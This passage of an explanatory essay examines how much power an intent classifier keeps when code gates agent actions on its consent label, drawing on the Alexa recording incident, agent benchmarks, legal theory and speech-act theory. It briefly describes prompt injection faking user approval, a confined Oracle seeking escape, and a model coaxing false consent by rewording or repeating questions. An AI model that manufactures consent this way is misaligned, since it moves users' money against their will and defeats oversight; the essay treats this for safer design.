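# How much power a model keeps when it only classifies what the user meant

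## What does the model still decide when code controls every action?

AI assistants now pay bills, change bookings and send messages for their users. One common way to make such a system safer is to have ordinary program code control its actions, instead of the language model that handles the conversation. This code, called a gate, lets an action run only when stated conditions hold, and one of them is usually that the user agreed. Code is bad at telling whether somebody agreed, so designers often leave that job to a model called an intent classifier, which reads the user's words and returns a label such as "consented", "refused" or "unclear". The classifier cannot move money or send anything itself, but the gate acts on its label, so the classifier partly determines what happens. How much it determines depends on what else the gate checks and how often the classifier misreads the user.

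This arrangement and its typical failure both predate today's language models. In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told a local television station that her Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, had recorded a conversation in her home and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The couple had been talking about hardwood floors, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*. According to Amazon's explanation, printed in full in Pullen (2018), *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, the Echo activated because a word in the background sounded like "Alexa". It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message and asked aloud to whom. It matched more background talk to a name in the contact list and asked whether that name was right. It then interpreted further background talk as the word "right"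 and sent the recording.

So the device did ask for confirmation. In a letter to two US senators that July, Amazon (2018) cited the confirmation step as the reason such events are "exceedingly rare". The senators, Jeff Flake and Chris Coons, had written in June that they feared the device "performed precisely how it was designed", as VentureBeat reported. Their worry was fair, because by Amazon's account every step ran as coded but acted on a misread input.

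### How the gate works

The design has four steps:

1. The user says or types something.
2. The intent classifier reads it and returns one label from a fixed list.
3. The gate checks the label together with its other conditions, for example that the account holds enough money.
4. If every condition holds, the action runs. If any fails, it does not, and the system asks again or stops.

The action runs if and only if the model's label is "consented" and all the other conditions hold. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the usual definition of the code part, which is a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" without calling a model.

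Commercial products have worked roughly this way for years. In Amazon's *Build Advanced Alexa Skills* (2018), the developer's code reads a field that starts at "NONE" and changes when the customer confirms or denies. Lex, the chatbot service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, returns "Confirmed", "Denied" or "None". With so few labels, one label can cover different situations. In an older Lex page, AWS's *confirmationStatus*, "None" covers both a user who hasn't been asked and a user who was asked but answered neither yes nor no. Lex can also classify answers more finely, and AWS's *Built-in slot types* describes how it turns words into Yes, No, Maybe or Don't know.

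For a version built around a language model, Lending Agent's *Fail-safe state machine* is a clear specimen, though the page is undated and unsigned and is useful only as an illustration. The software walks a customer through a loan application. When the model judges that the customer has agreed to something, it emits a tag, "consent_acknowledged". Code then checks whether that consent is the one due at this point and whether the earlier steps are complete. If so, it records the consent, and if not, it drops the tag. A missing or malformed tag changes nothing, so the default is that no regulated step happens. (Not every gate defaults this way. The one in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the call through if the gate's own code crashes.)

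As a running example, suppose a user asks a bank assistant to pay the rent. The assistant displays the details (£900 to the landlord today, with a £4 fee) and asks whether to go ahead. The payee is known, the balance is sufficient and the amount is under the daily limit. The user replies, "sounds fine I guess, what was the fee again?"

If the classifier returns "consented", £904 leaves the account, because every other condition already holds. The user may learn the fee only afterwards. If it returns "refused", the code cancels the proposal, and the rent stays unpaid until the user starts over. If it abstains by returning "unclear", the code holds the payment while the assistant states the fee and asks again, which takes one more turn. The user's words, the balance and the code are the same in all three cases. "Refused" would be a strange reading of that reply, but a sensible person could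 defend either "consented" or "unclear".

### Why designers choose it

The alternative to controlling actions with code is to give the model the rules in its instructions and let it act. Salesforce moved its Agentforce product from an earlier version to a mix of fixed code and model reasoning in February 2026. It reports that in the earlier version, identical requests could take different routes and even simple conversations needed at least three model calls, and that "the agent decided" does not satisfy a compliance review. In *Deterministic flow control for LLM agents*, the health-technology company Doccla says it aims to keep the flow and validation in code and have the model only interpret language, so that the model cannot skip steps or accept invalid answers.

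Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, ran a customer-service agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated airline and retail customers. When the agent only had the airline's policy in its instructions, 66.3% of its calls that changed a booking or other record broke the policy clauses that the researchers checked. With a gate in front of the tools, the rate was 2.6%. On retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Most of the gate's refusals, 61% on airline and 84% on retail, came when the agent tried to act before the user had said yes. The agent was a 26-billion-parameter model, small by the standards of late 2026, and a frontier model might well do better without a gate.

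In Yu and colleagues' design, the gate also takes facts only from tool results and the user's own turns, never from the agent's claims. A planted document that convinces the agent that "the user has approved this transfer" therefore doesn't affect the gate's decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states as a general theorem that if the code that authorises actions is correct and every action passes through it, no model output can cause an action that the code denies.

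The theorem guarantees less than it seems to when the code relies on a consent label. Lending Agent's documentation says a reviewer should be able to conclude that the model, "alone or in collusion with a malicious customer", cannot produce an outcome the rules would not produce. But the rules treat a consent tag as consent if it arrives at the right moment, so if the model applies the tag wrongly at that moment, the code follows its rules and acts without the customer's consent. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) is more careful, noting that passing its own gate does not guarantee that the user intends the action.

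Salesforce advises architects never to let the language model set the variable that opens a gate. Its worked example is also a bank transfer, where the advice is easy to follow because code can check the account details, amount, limit and balance. The advice is harder to follow when the user gives consent in free text, because something has to interpret the text first.

### Can code do the reading?

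Code can do a limited amount of interpretation itself. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks irreversible actions, and one version lets the user override the block. It searches the last three user messages for words such as "yes", "ok", "please" and "sounds good", and ignores a match if a word like "not" or "don't" comes before it. The bank user's reply, "Sounds fine", is not on the list, so it would lead to another question, which happens to be a good result. "Ok, what was the fee again?" would count as consent, and so would "please wait", going by the printed list. Kang and colleagues say that the detector's effects on safety and usefulness have not been validated.

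*NOMOS* has a similar check for whether the user asked for any change, and it made two opposite errors in the same set of travel tasks. It blocked a legitimate request to "add an event" because the sentence contained none of the verbs it looks for. It also let a planted instruction create a calendar entry because the user had asked for an email, which was enough to satisfy the check.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an in-car assistant with a gate that blocks sensitive actions unless the history contains a question that the user affirmed. The assistant did best on tasks where code could look up the answer, succeeding in all three attempts on 70% of them, compared with 40% of tasks with ambiguous requests. There were only ten tasks of each kind, so the exact gap means little, but the explanation is convincing. Code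 can check that the agent asked and got a "yes", but it can't determine whether the agent should have asked, a judgment the system leaves to a model.

*KAIJU* (2026) doesn't use a model to interpret what the user meant. Its "intent" is a number fixed by whoever started the task: 0 for a routine scheduler, 1 for a human operator, and 2 for an explicit override. No model can raise it. But the number only represents who is asking and how much they may do. The bank's user is already entitled to make the transfer, so the number can't establish whether they meant to. A button also avoids interpretation, especially with a bound confirmation, where code ties the approval to one displayed action and voids it if any detail changes. However, the user has to leave the conversation to press it.

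### Consent, confirmation and understanding

"The user agreed" can stand for three separate facts, and a gate may need any of them.

The bank user consented to some kind of rent payment by asking for one. Every consent has a scope, meaning the actions, targets and amounts it covers, but people seldom spell it out.

Confirmation means approving one exact action now, such as paying £900 to a particular landlord today with a particular fee. The τ²-bench airline policy requires this kind of confirmation: the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes before it changes a booking.

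Understanding means grasping what the action entails. A customer who asks what the fee was does not have the fee in mind, even if they meant "sounds fine" as agreement. A clear "yes" would not have proved understanding either. Lending Agent has a separate condition for this, "adequate explanation acknowledged", but a customer can acknowledge an explanation without following it.

Designers sometimes change which fact a policy requires. For a different benchmark, Yu and colleagues first wrote a banking policy that required a confirmation turn. Each task in that benchmark is a single instruction, with no user available to confirm, so they instead required that the user's own words ask for the change. The stray calendar entry shows the risk of relying on this weaker fact, because a request for one thing was accepted as consent to another.

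Even when a gate requires confirmation, someone must decide how much one "yes" approves. If an agent announces three changes and the user says yes once, *NOMOS* counts that as approval of only one change. If the attempt fails, a retry needs another yes. When one yes covers the whole announced batch, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate falls from 66.3% to 36.8% in the same conversations, so nearly half of the measured violations depend on the stricter rule.

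### Two ways to be wrong

For any one of these facts the classifier can err in two directions. With consent to the transfer as the fact in question:

| | Label is "consented" | Label is "refused" or "unclear" |
|---|---|---|
| **User consented** | Correct: the transfer can run | Missed consent: the user must repeat themselves or give up |
| **User did not consent** | False consent: the transfer can run against the user's will | Correct: the gate stays shut |

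The false consent rate is the share of cases where the user did not consent (bottom row) that the classifier labelled as consent (left-hand column). The missed consent rate is the share of cases where the user did consent (top row) that the classifier labelled as non-consent (right-hand column). Some papers call the first a miss rate or false-negative rate and the second a false-block rate or false-positive rate, because they describe the classifier as an alarm for unauthorised actions.

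The two rates should be reported separately because most people who reach a confirmation question do want to go ahead. Suppose 900 of 1,000 bank users consent and 100 do not. A classifier that always returns "consented" is right 90% of the time, but its false consent rate is 100%. The figures in Amazon's letter could mislead in a similar way. The letter compares fewer than ten complaints about unintended messages with billions of conversations a month, but nearly all of those conversations gave no opportunity for false consent. The relevant figure would be how often Alexa registered a "yes" when it asked and nobody had agreed. Complaints are also a poor count of the errors, since the Portland couple found out only because the man who received the recording called them.

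### Who does the labelling

In Lending Agent, the model that talks to the customer also emits the consent tag. This takes little extra compute, and the model has the whole conversation in front of it. But one misreading can cause errors in both the proposed action and the consent tag that the gate receives. If the bank assistant mistakes "sounds fine I guess" for a go-ahead, it will propose the transfer and also report consent to it.

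The other arrangement uses a permission checker, a separate model that judges whether the user authorised what the acting agent proposes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses one to check, before each call that changes something, whether the user requested the call or a tool error requires it. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also has one in its auto mode. The extra check takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, which has a model read the whole dialogue before every call that changes something, their airline simulations took 74% longer on average. The checker is also not necessarily independent, since one built on a similar model may well misread the same sentence. But it has access to the call itself, which a bare consent tag leaves out, so if the user agreed to £900 and the agent is about to send £9,000, the checker has both figures.

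## How much can a model change by choosing the label?

The gate in the rent example follows a one-line rule:

open = (rules satisfied) AND (label = consent)

Let R be 1 if every condition apart from consent holds, and 0 otherwise. Let L be 1 if the label is "consented", and 0 otherwise. The gate multiplies R by L and opens only if the result is 1.

When R is 0, the product is 0 whatever the label, so a model cannot get a payment that exceeds the balance approved by reporting that the user agreed to it. It also cannot invent an action, because the label only concerns a proposal that already exists, and no value of L creates a second transfer. But when R is 1, the product equals L, so the model can open any gate whose other conditions hold. It can also keep any gate shut, because the product is 0 whenever L is 0, whether or not the rules are satisfied.

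The user's actual consent, which we can call C, is not in the formula. Designers hope that L equals C, but the gate receives only L.

### How often the label matters

A label is pivotal when changing it alone would change what the gate does. Suppose the bank assistant receives 10,000 payment requests in a month and the rules reject 1,500 of them whatever the label, for example because the balance is too low. The label determines whether the money moves in the other 8,500, so it is pivotal in 85% of requests. Stricter rules would lower that percentage but would also block payments that people want.

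Pivotality measures exposure to error, and a classifier that reads every user correctly is pivotal exactly as often as a broken one.

Adding readers reduces the number of users for whom the first reader's label decides the outcome. Suppose that 7,650 of the 8,500 users consent and 850 do not, and that each reader is right 90% of the time in both groups, with independent errors. If the gate requires "consented" from two readers, the first label decides the outcome only when the second reader has returned "consented". If the gate follows the majority of three readers, the first label decides the outcome only when the other two disagree.

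| Arrangement | First label pivotal | Of these, user did not consent | Expected false consents | Expected missed consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 8,500 | 850 | 85 | 765 |
| Two readers, both needed | 6,970 | 85 | about 9 | about 1,450 |
| Three readers, majority | 1,530 | 153 | about 24 | about 214 |

Requiring two readers to agree barely reduces the overall number of cases the first label decides, because most users do consent and the second reader usually agrees. It helps with the 850 users who did not consent, since the first label now decides the outcome for only 85 of them, but it also nearly doubles the number of missed consents. A majority vote of three readers produces fewer false consents and fewer missed consents than a single reader, but more false consents than two readers who must agree.

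All of this depends on the readers making different mistakes. If they misread the same sentences, all three arrangements produce the same 85 false consents and 765 missed ones, and the bank gains nothing from paying for extra models. Two copies of one model reading the same transcript probably make nearly the same mistakes. A check that involves no reading is more likely to be independent. One example is a bound confirmation, where the user presses a button tied to this exact payment. If the gate also requires that confirmation, the label can still block the payment but can no longer release it by itself.

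### How much one label can convey

The other measure, from information theory, is the number of bits a label carries. One bit is the information needed to pick between two equally likely possibilities. A choice among n labels carries at most log₂ n bits, so a binary label carries at most 1 bit and a three-way label at most about 1.58. If nine labels in ten are "consented", a binary label carries only about 0.47 bits on average, because the reader could usually have guessed it.

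*Empowerment* (2013) uses the same quantity to measure an agent's influence on its surroundings. It defines that influence as a channel capacity, the most information the agent's choice of actions can pass to its later sensor readings. For the bank's classifier, the user's account can replace the sensors. The capacity is then 1 bit when a request passes the rules and zero when it fails, which averages 0.85 bits over the 10,000 requests. A third label does not raise the capacity, because "refused" and "unclear" both leave the money where it is, even though they lead to different conversations.

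A low capacity protects against some attacks. An eight-digit account number takes about 26.6 bits, so a compromised classifier can't pass a thief's account number to the gate in one label. A model that writes the payment instruction itself could easily include the number.

But capacity limits the variety of outcomes and is a poor guide to the harm they can do. The amount and payee are already in the proposal, so the same "consented" label can release £904 of rent or a £250,000 house deposit. In a batch of 99 such rent payments and one such deposit, the label on the deposit controls about 74% of the money. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which applies the influence measure to language models, links higher influence to higher expected reward on the assumption that rewards are uniformly distributed. Payment sizes are far from uniform, and a classifier's errors may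 be concentrated on the large payments.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a similar restriction for a much more dangerous system. Their "Oracle" is an AI that may only answer questions. They assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it aims to escape its confinement, and that at least one possible output would get it released. Their "low-bandwidth" design restricts it to a list of answers that the designers know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list is just "yes" and "no".

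An intent classifier also chooses from a short list of answers, but that alone doesn't make it as safe as the Oracle. The Oracle is safe because no answer on its list is dangerous, and keeping the list short only makes it easier to vet. The classifier's list deliberately includes an answer that makes the code carry out a proposal, so that answer is only as safe as the proposal.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show that answers which are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. They might get five bits from each of two Oracles, but each Oracle could then deliver half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that each answer's reward be settled before the next question, and that the Oracle optimize only for that reward. Consent labels can also combine,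 since a process with ten consent steps has 1,024 possible patterns of labels. A slight bias towards "consented" at every step is enough for harm to accumulate, even if the classifier isn't aiming for a particular pattern. It would be surprising if a present-day intent classifier planned its labels that way.

Their last warning concerns questions where giving an answer can make it true. To illustrate this, they trained a small program to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors react to its predictions. A company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 if the program publicly predicts 6. The program learned only from rounds in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but stayed above zero when its predictions were public.

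Consent is a fairly good question by this standard, because the user's intent was fixed before the classifier returned a label. But grading the classifier by what happens next causes a problem. If the developer counts a completed payment as evidence of consent, the label "consented" creates its own evidence, because it causes the gate to complete the payment. Users who never notice the payment, or who can't face disputing it, make the classifier look even better.

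### Powers that come with the role

So far the model has only picked a label. Developers often give the same model related tasks, and some of these matter more than choosing the label.

The model may also have to extract the details of a request. If a user says "pay Sam the fifty I owe him", the model turns those words into a payee and an amount. The code then checks that the payee is on the saved list and that the amount is under the limit. If the user has saved two Sams, either one passes. R is no longer independent of the model, because the rules test values that the model supplied. With 20 saved payees and any whole-pound amount up to £1,000, the model can choose among 20,000 payments or none, which is about 14.3 bits instead of 1. Showing the user the full details before asking them to confirm restores some of the lost protection, if the user reads them.

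A model can also choose which gate applies. A bank might require confirmation for payments to other people but not for transfers between the user's own accounts. If the model classifies a request as a transfer between the user's own accounts, it removes the consent requirement, so there is no consent label that could be wrong. Lending Agent's design avoids this problem by having code determine which consent is due at each point.

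The wording of the question also affects what counts as consent. "Shall I pay £904 to your landlord now?" requires a yes, while "Anything else before I pay the rent?" lets a "no" count as agreement. The timing of the question matters too. A user who has just said "great, thanks" about something else is more likely to give another pleasant reply, which the classifier may label as consent.

A model that both asks for consent and records it can produce the consent it reports. It proposes the payment, words the question, reads the reply and, if the reply is unclear, asks again. Suppose a user does not consent but keeps giving non-committal replies, and the classifier has a 5% chance of mistaking each reply for consent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false consent is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, after five rounds, and about 40% after ten. The false consent rate per reply is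 still 5%, so a test on single replies would miss the problem. Real users also get tired and say yes to end the conversation, which is arguably a worse failure because the label is then correct.

The Portland recording had this structure. After each question, the Echo could take background talk as an answer. If it had never asked, it could not have misheard that talk as confirmation.

All of this can happen without the model having bad motives. Training that rewards completed tasks could favour wordings that get more users to say yes, and the log would still show a question followed by an answer. Developers can easily remove several of these powers by hard-coding the question's wording and limiting how many times the system may ask.

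### Who controls a decision

Alexander Hamilton's argument that courts have little power applies only partly to a model that judges whether a user consented. In *Federalist 78* (1788), he defended the proposed American courts as the least dangerous branch of government because they controlled neither the army nor the budget and had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". The model likewise has no access to the money and only gives a judgment. But Hamilton's courts relied on other officials, who could hesitate or refuse to carry out a ruling, whereas a consent gate acts automatically when it receives the label "consented".

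Lawyers have also long argued over where a judge's power lies. In *Say It with Music*, the American judge Jerome Frank (1948) summarised the conventional theory of a court decision as R × F = D, meaning that the rules (R) applied to the facts (F) yield the decision (D). Frank used the multiplication sign as a loose metaphor, but it is literal in the consent gate, where R is the code, F is the label and D is the opening of the gate.

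Frank thought the formula misleading because it treats F as given. A trial judge learns about the events from witnesses, who may have misperceived, misremembered or lied, and decides whom to believe. Frank therefore rewrote the formula as R × SF = D, where SF is the judge's subjective view of the facts.

He also argued that this part of the job largely escapes review. In his example, Mr Angry sues Mr Brash for assault. One witness saw the blow, and two others swear that they were with Brash all day and that no assault happened. If the judge believes the one witness, an appeal court will not interfere, because it did not see or hear the witnesses. It can correct an error about the law, because that error appears in writing.

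A judge who understands this can exploit it. Frank recalled a trial from his years as a young lawyer in which the judge ruled against Frank's side on every doubtful question of evidence, then decided the case in that side's favour. The judge later explained that the other party was right about the law but that the result would have been unjust, "so I decided to lick him on the facts". He had made the earlier rulings to leave the other party nothing to appeal. Frank doubted that many judges did this deliberately and thought it was usually unconscious or half-conscious.

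Making the rules more precise does not remove the problem. A scholar had claimed that some rules, such as the requirement that two people witness a will, work with the inevitability of a guillotine. Frank replied in *Are Judges Human?* (1931) that the rule really begins "If the judge thinks that two persons witnessed the will". Similarly, a gate's condition "if the user consented" really means "if the classifier labels the reply as consent". Frank added that a precise rule can guide people in coaching witnesses. Any gate with a known list of consenting phrases has this weakness, because an agent that needs a "sounds good" can ask a question that tends to get one.

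The parallel is weaker when it comes to review. A written record of testimony omits the witness's manner, but a typed reply can be kept in full, and an auditor can give it to the same model many times or to a different model. Spoken replies are closer to Frank's courtroom, since a transcript drops the tone of voice. The classifier's power over the facts can therefore be reviewed in a way the trial judge's could not, but only if somebody keeps the user's words and reads them.

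Economists have a more general account of the same split. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is any good. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows the answer, she picks her favourite project and earns B. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because she has nothing better to go on. She can then expect αB, where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own research, is:

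EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers the cases in which the boss could overrule the subordinate but has no reason to, so the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

In the consent gate, the code has formal authority but never learns for itself what the user meant, so E is zero and only eαB is left. The result depends entirely on how often the classifier can tell what the user meant and how well its labels serve the user. A human supervisor who reads 200 of the 10,000 transcripts before the payments go out raises E to 2%. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are likely where one person approves payments for thousands of impatient customers.

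The analogy has limits. Unlike a classifier, the paper's subordinate has his own interests and works harder when he has more say. The paper's boss also chooses to rubber-stamp after weighing the alternative, while the code has no alternative.

### Is the classifier only an instrument?

A sceptic could reply that this overstates the classifier's power. A thermostat turns on the heating when its thermometer reads below 18 degrees. The reading is pivotal whenever the boiler works, and it carries one bit to the boiler, yet nobody thinks that the thermometer has power over the house. It only measures the temperature, which determines whether the heating turns on. On this view, a consent classifier likewise only detects whether the user agreed, and the user's agreement determines what happens.

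Much of this is right. If L always equalled C, the gate would compute R × C, and the user would control the outcome no matter how much it depended on the label. Errors alone don't show that the model has power either, because thermometers also make errors, and we call that a fault rather than power.

If two thermometers in the same room give different readings, a technician can put both in melting ice to find out which is off. But if two competent people disagree about how to label "sounds fine I guess, what was the fee again?", there may be nothing to test their answers against, since the user may not have decided yet. When the words and context leave the right label open, the reader has discretion, and the reader's tendencies will determine the outcome.

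*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) sets out three kinds of discretion that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished. An official may have to use judgment in applying a standard, may have the final word, or may be free of any standard set by the authority that gave the task, though ordinary standards of rationality, fairness and effectiveness still apply. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion only in the first sense, while one who may pick any five has it in the third. The classifier resembles the first sergeant because it has a standard to meet, which is what the user meant. If nobody reviews the label before the money moves, the classifier also has the final word.

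A model's label can be final and still be wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrates this with a game in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Once a game has an official scorer, the players can't change the scorer's rulings, but the scorer can still misapply the scoring rule. Hart contrasts this with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is whatever the scorer chooses. A consent gate should work like the game with a scoring rule. If the operator keeps the labels and discards the conversations, users will find it hard to tell whether the model is applying a rule or using its own discretion.

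Two groups have measured something close to how much discretion ordinary language leaves to a model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. They gave five open-weight models a set of real chatbot conversations and asked whether each response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in more than 85%.

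The disagreement followed a pattern. He and colleagues also told the models to read the rules narrowly or broadly. In cases where this instruction reversed the answer, all five models tended on average to give the broad reading's answer when they had no instruction, though for some rules most of them favored the narrow one. The researchers did not test consent. If the same tendency applied there, a model would tend to read a "yes" as covering more than the user had in mind, which would matter most for requests that don't state their scope.

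Better wording greatly reduced disagreement. In a separate experiment, one model applied each rule under twelve methods of interpretation, and the researchers measured the disagreement on a scale where 0 is unanimity and 1 is an even split. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413. When it was rewritten as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", it scored 0.033.

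Some rewrites also changed what the rule requires. One rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and similar cruelty, and the new version only forbids promoting or condoning it. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning. But a soup recipe clearly passes the new rule and arguably fails the old one. The bank could similarly narrow its question from "did the user consent?" to "did the user reply with an unqualified yes after seeing the amount and payee?" Readers would agree more often, but the bank would miss more cases of genuine consent.

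In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) offer a way to count the cases that leave room for discretion. They studied annotators who choose the better of two chatbot responses, which is a common way to produce training data. They used GPT-4o to judge which response each of 21 principles favoured, then sorted the pairs into three groups. In "consensus", at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so the annotator has only one legitimate choice. In "conflict", principles favour different responses, and in "indifference", no principle favours either. Both of these groups leave the annotator room for discretion.

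Conflict occurred in 15–20% of pairs across two public datasets. When there was a consensus, human annotators went against it in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases, and a small Llama model in 66.1% and 48.2%. GPT-4o did so in under 1%, but the consensus came from its own judgments, so some of the human "arbitrariness" may also be GPT-4o's mistakes.

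They also compared how annotators ranked conflicting principles, on a scale from 0% for identical rankings to 100% for reversed ones. GPT-4o's rankings differed from the human annotators' by 35.1% on the first dataset and 25.1% on the second. So a model can follow clear principles closely and still decide unclear cases differently from people.

Neither study shows that consent labels are this unstable. The models are now old, and "humanity's benefit" is far vaguer than whether somebody agreed to pay £904. I expect most replies to a direct question about a payment to be clear.

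Buyl and colleagues' three groups still fit these replies well. "Yes, pay it" is a case of consensus, because every sensible criterion for consent supports the same label. The reply about the fee is a case of conflict, because "sounds fine" counts for consent and the question counts against it. A reply such as "my sister's visiting on Friday" is a case of indifference.

A bank could write down its criteria, have people apply each one separately to a sample of replies, and count the replies on which they don't reach consensus. If those make up 5% of the sample, then in 8,075 of the 8,500 requests where the label is pivotal, the user's words settle the label and the classifier only reports it, sometimes wrongly. In the other 425, the model's tendencies determine the label. Human clerks would lean in different directions on these requests, but a single model will probably lean the same way on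 nearly all of them, and again the next month, at every bank that uses it.

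## What is a "yes", according to theories of speech acts and conversation?

A consent label can be correct only if it matches some fact about the user. That fact could be a decision in the user's head, something the user did by speaking, or something the user and the listener achieved together. Philosophers of language and researchers who study recorded conversations have argued about this since the 1950s. They had human listeners in mind, but their answers lead to different labels for the same reply.

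### Three acts in one reply

In *How to do things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin separated three acts that a speaker usually performs at once. The locutionary act is uttering words with a particular meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asking, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as convincing or alarming somebody. A man who says "You can't do that" protests in saying it, and may stop the other person by saying it.

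In the bank example, the user answered the proposal to pay the rent with "sounds fine I guess, what was the fee again?" The locutionary act is saying that the payment seems acceptable and asking how much the fee is. The perlocutionary act is whatever the reply brings about, which might be £904 leaving the account or the assistant repeating the fee. The illocutionary act is harder to identify, because the user may have authorised the payment and asked a separate question out of curiosity, or may have given a first impression and put off deciding until they hear the fee.

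The consent label is a claim about which illocutionary act the user performed. Austin noted that people can agree on what words somebody used, what they meant and what they referred to, and still disagree about whether the words were an order, a threat or advice. So even a complete transcript doesn't guarantee a correct label. Speakers can remove most of the doubt by naming the act, as in "I authorise this payment", but bank customers rarely do. They may instead say "I agree" or "sounds fine", either of which can give approval or only describe the speaker's attitude.

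Austin also distinguished "I ordered him and he obeyed" from "I got him to obey". When a model wrongly labels a user's message as consent, the message causes the code to pay, but the user never told it to.

### What an act of consent requires

The American philosopher John Searle described four conditions that an act such as a request or a promise must meet to succeed. The table shows them for a request to pass the salt, and the right-hand column adapts them to consent.

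| Condition | Request to pass the salt | Consent to the rent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional content | The words concern a future act by the listener | The words concern this payment, with its amount, payee, date and fee |
| Preparatory | The listener is able to pass the salt | The account belongs to the user |
| Sincerity | The speaker wants the salt | The user is willing for the payment to go out |
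| Essential | The words count as an attempt to get the listener to pass it | The words count as permission to pay |

Code can check the preparatory condition against the bank's records. Displaying the full proposal before asking settles much of the propositional content. Only the user knows whether the sincerity condition holds, but Searle accepted that an insincere promise is still a promise, and the same seems true of an insincere "yes". That leaves the essential condition for the classifier to judge.

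Searle used these conditions in *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975) to explain how people perform one speech act by performing another. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability. At a dinner table the answer is obvious, so the listener looks for a further purpose. A request is the natural guess, because being able to pass the salt is one of the conditions for requesting it. By the same reasoning, a bank user who answers the proposal with "Can you make it Friday?" is asking for a different date, and so has turned down a payment today without using a negative word.

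Searle's account is less helpful with "what was the fee again?" The user may not remember the fee, so the listener has no reason to look for a further purpose. The user could still have one, such as putting the payment on hold. When the literal act makes sense by itself, the listener can't use Searle's method to tell whether the speaker is also performing a second act.

### What the user implies

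In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) distinguished what people say from what they imply, which he called implicature. In his example, somebody asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but has implied something worse, perhaps that he is the sort of person who would steal.

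Listeners can work this out because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Grice spelled out that assumption as a set of maxims: give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative.

Suppose the bank user answers the proposal with "My salary comes in on Friday." The definition in *Grice on Implicature* gives three conditions for reading this as "not today". First, the assistant presumes that the user is cooperating. Second, to keep that presumption, it has to suppose that the user thinks the payment should wait, since otherwise the remark would be irrelevant. Third, the user must expect the assistant to be able to work this out. How often models make such inferences has to be tested, but a classifier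 that only looks for words of agreement and refusal can't make this one, because the reply contains neither.

The maxims also apply to the harder reply, "sounds fine I guess". A plain "yes" would have been more informative, so the user may have had a reason to avoid it. "I guess" may mark a lack of evidence, which makes sense if the user has forgotten the fee. The question about the fee is most relevant if the fee could change the decision. These inferences support the label "unclear". However, Grice mentions that social maxims such as "Be polite" also produce implicatures, and some people routinely add "I guess" because they dislike sounding bossy. A classifier that receives only one message can't tell whether the phrase expresses doubt or politeness, though a bank clerk who knew the customer could.

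Speakers can also cancel an implicature. If the user adds "never mind, just pay it", the doubt about the fee is gone. This matters in text chat, where people often spread one thought over several short messages. A classifier that labels "sounds fine" immediately may miss an "actually wait" that arrives a few seconds later.

### Why "okay" may only mean "I hear you"

These theories concentrate on the speaker. In *Contributing to Discourse*, the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued that saying the right sentence is not enough, because the people talking must also establish that the listener understood it. In one of the casual British conversations they studied, which researchers had secretly recorded, a man asks how much time off somebody called Norman gets. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". Only when the questioner accepts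 this answer can both men be confident that the question was understood.

Clark and Schaefer call this process grounding. It ends when both sides believe that the listener has understood "well enough for current purposes". Listeners give five kinds of evidence that they have understood, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples show what a bank user might do after the assistant describes the payment.

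| Evidence of understanding | The bank user |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | stays on the line |
| A relevant next contribution | asks, "Will it arrive today?" |
| Acknowledgement | says "uh-huh" or "okay" |
| Demonstration | says, "So £904 leaves my account" |
| Verbatim display | says, "£900, and a £4 fee" |

For a payment, the last two should perhaps be in the opposite order. A user who adds the fee to the rent shows that they understand how the fee affects their balance, while repeating a figure shows only that they heard it, which is enough for a telephone number.

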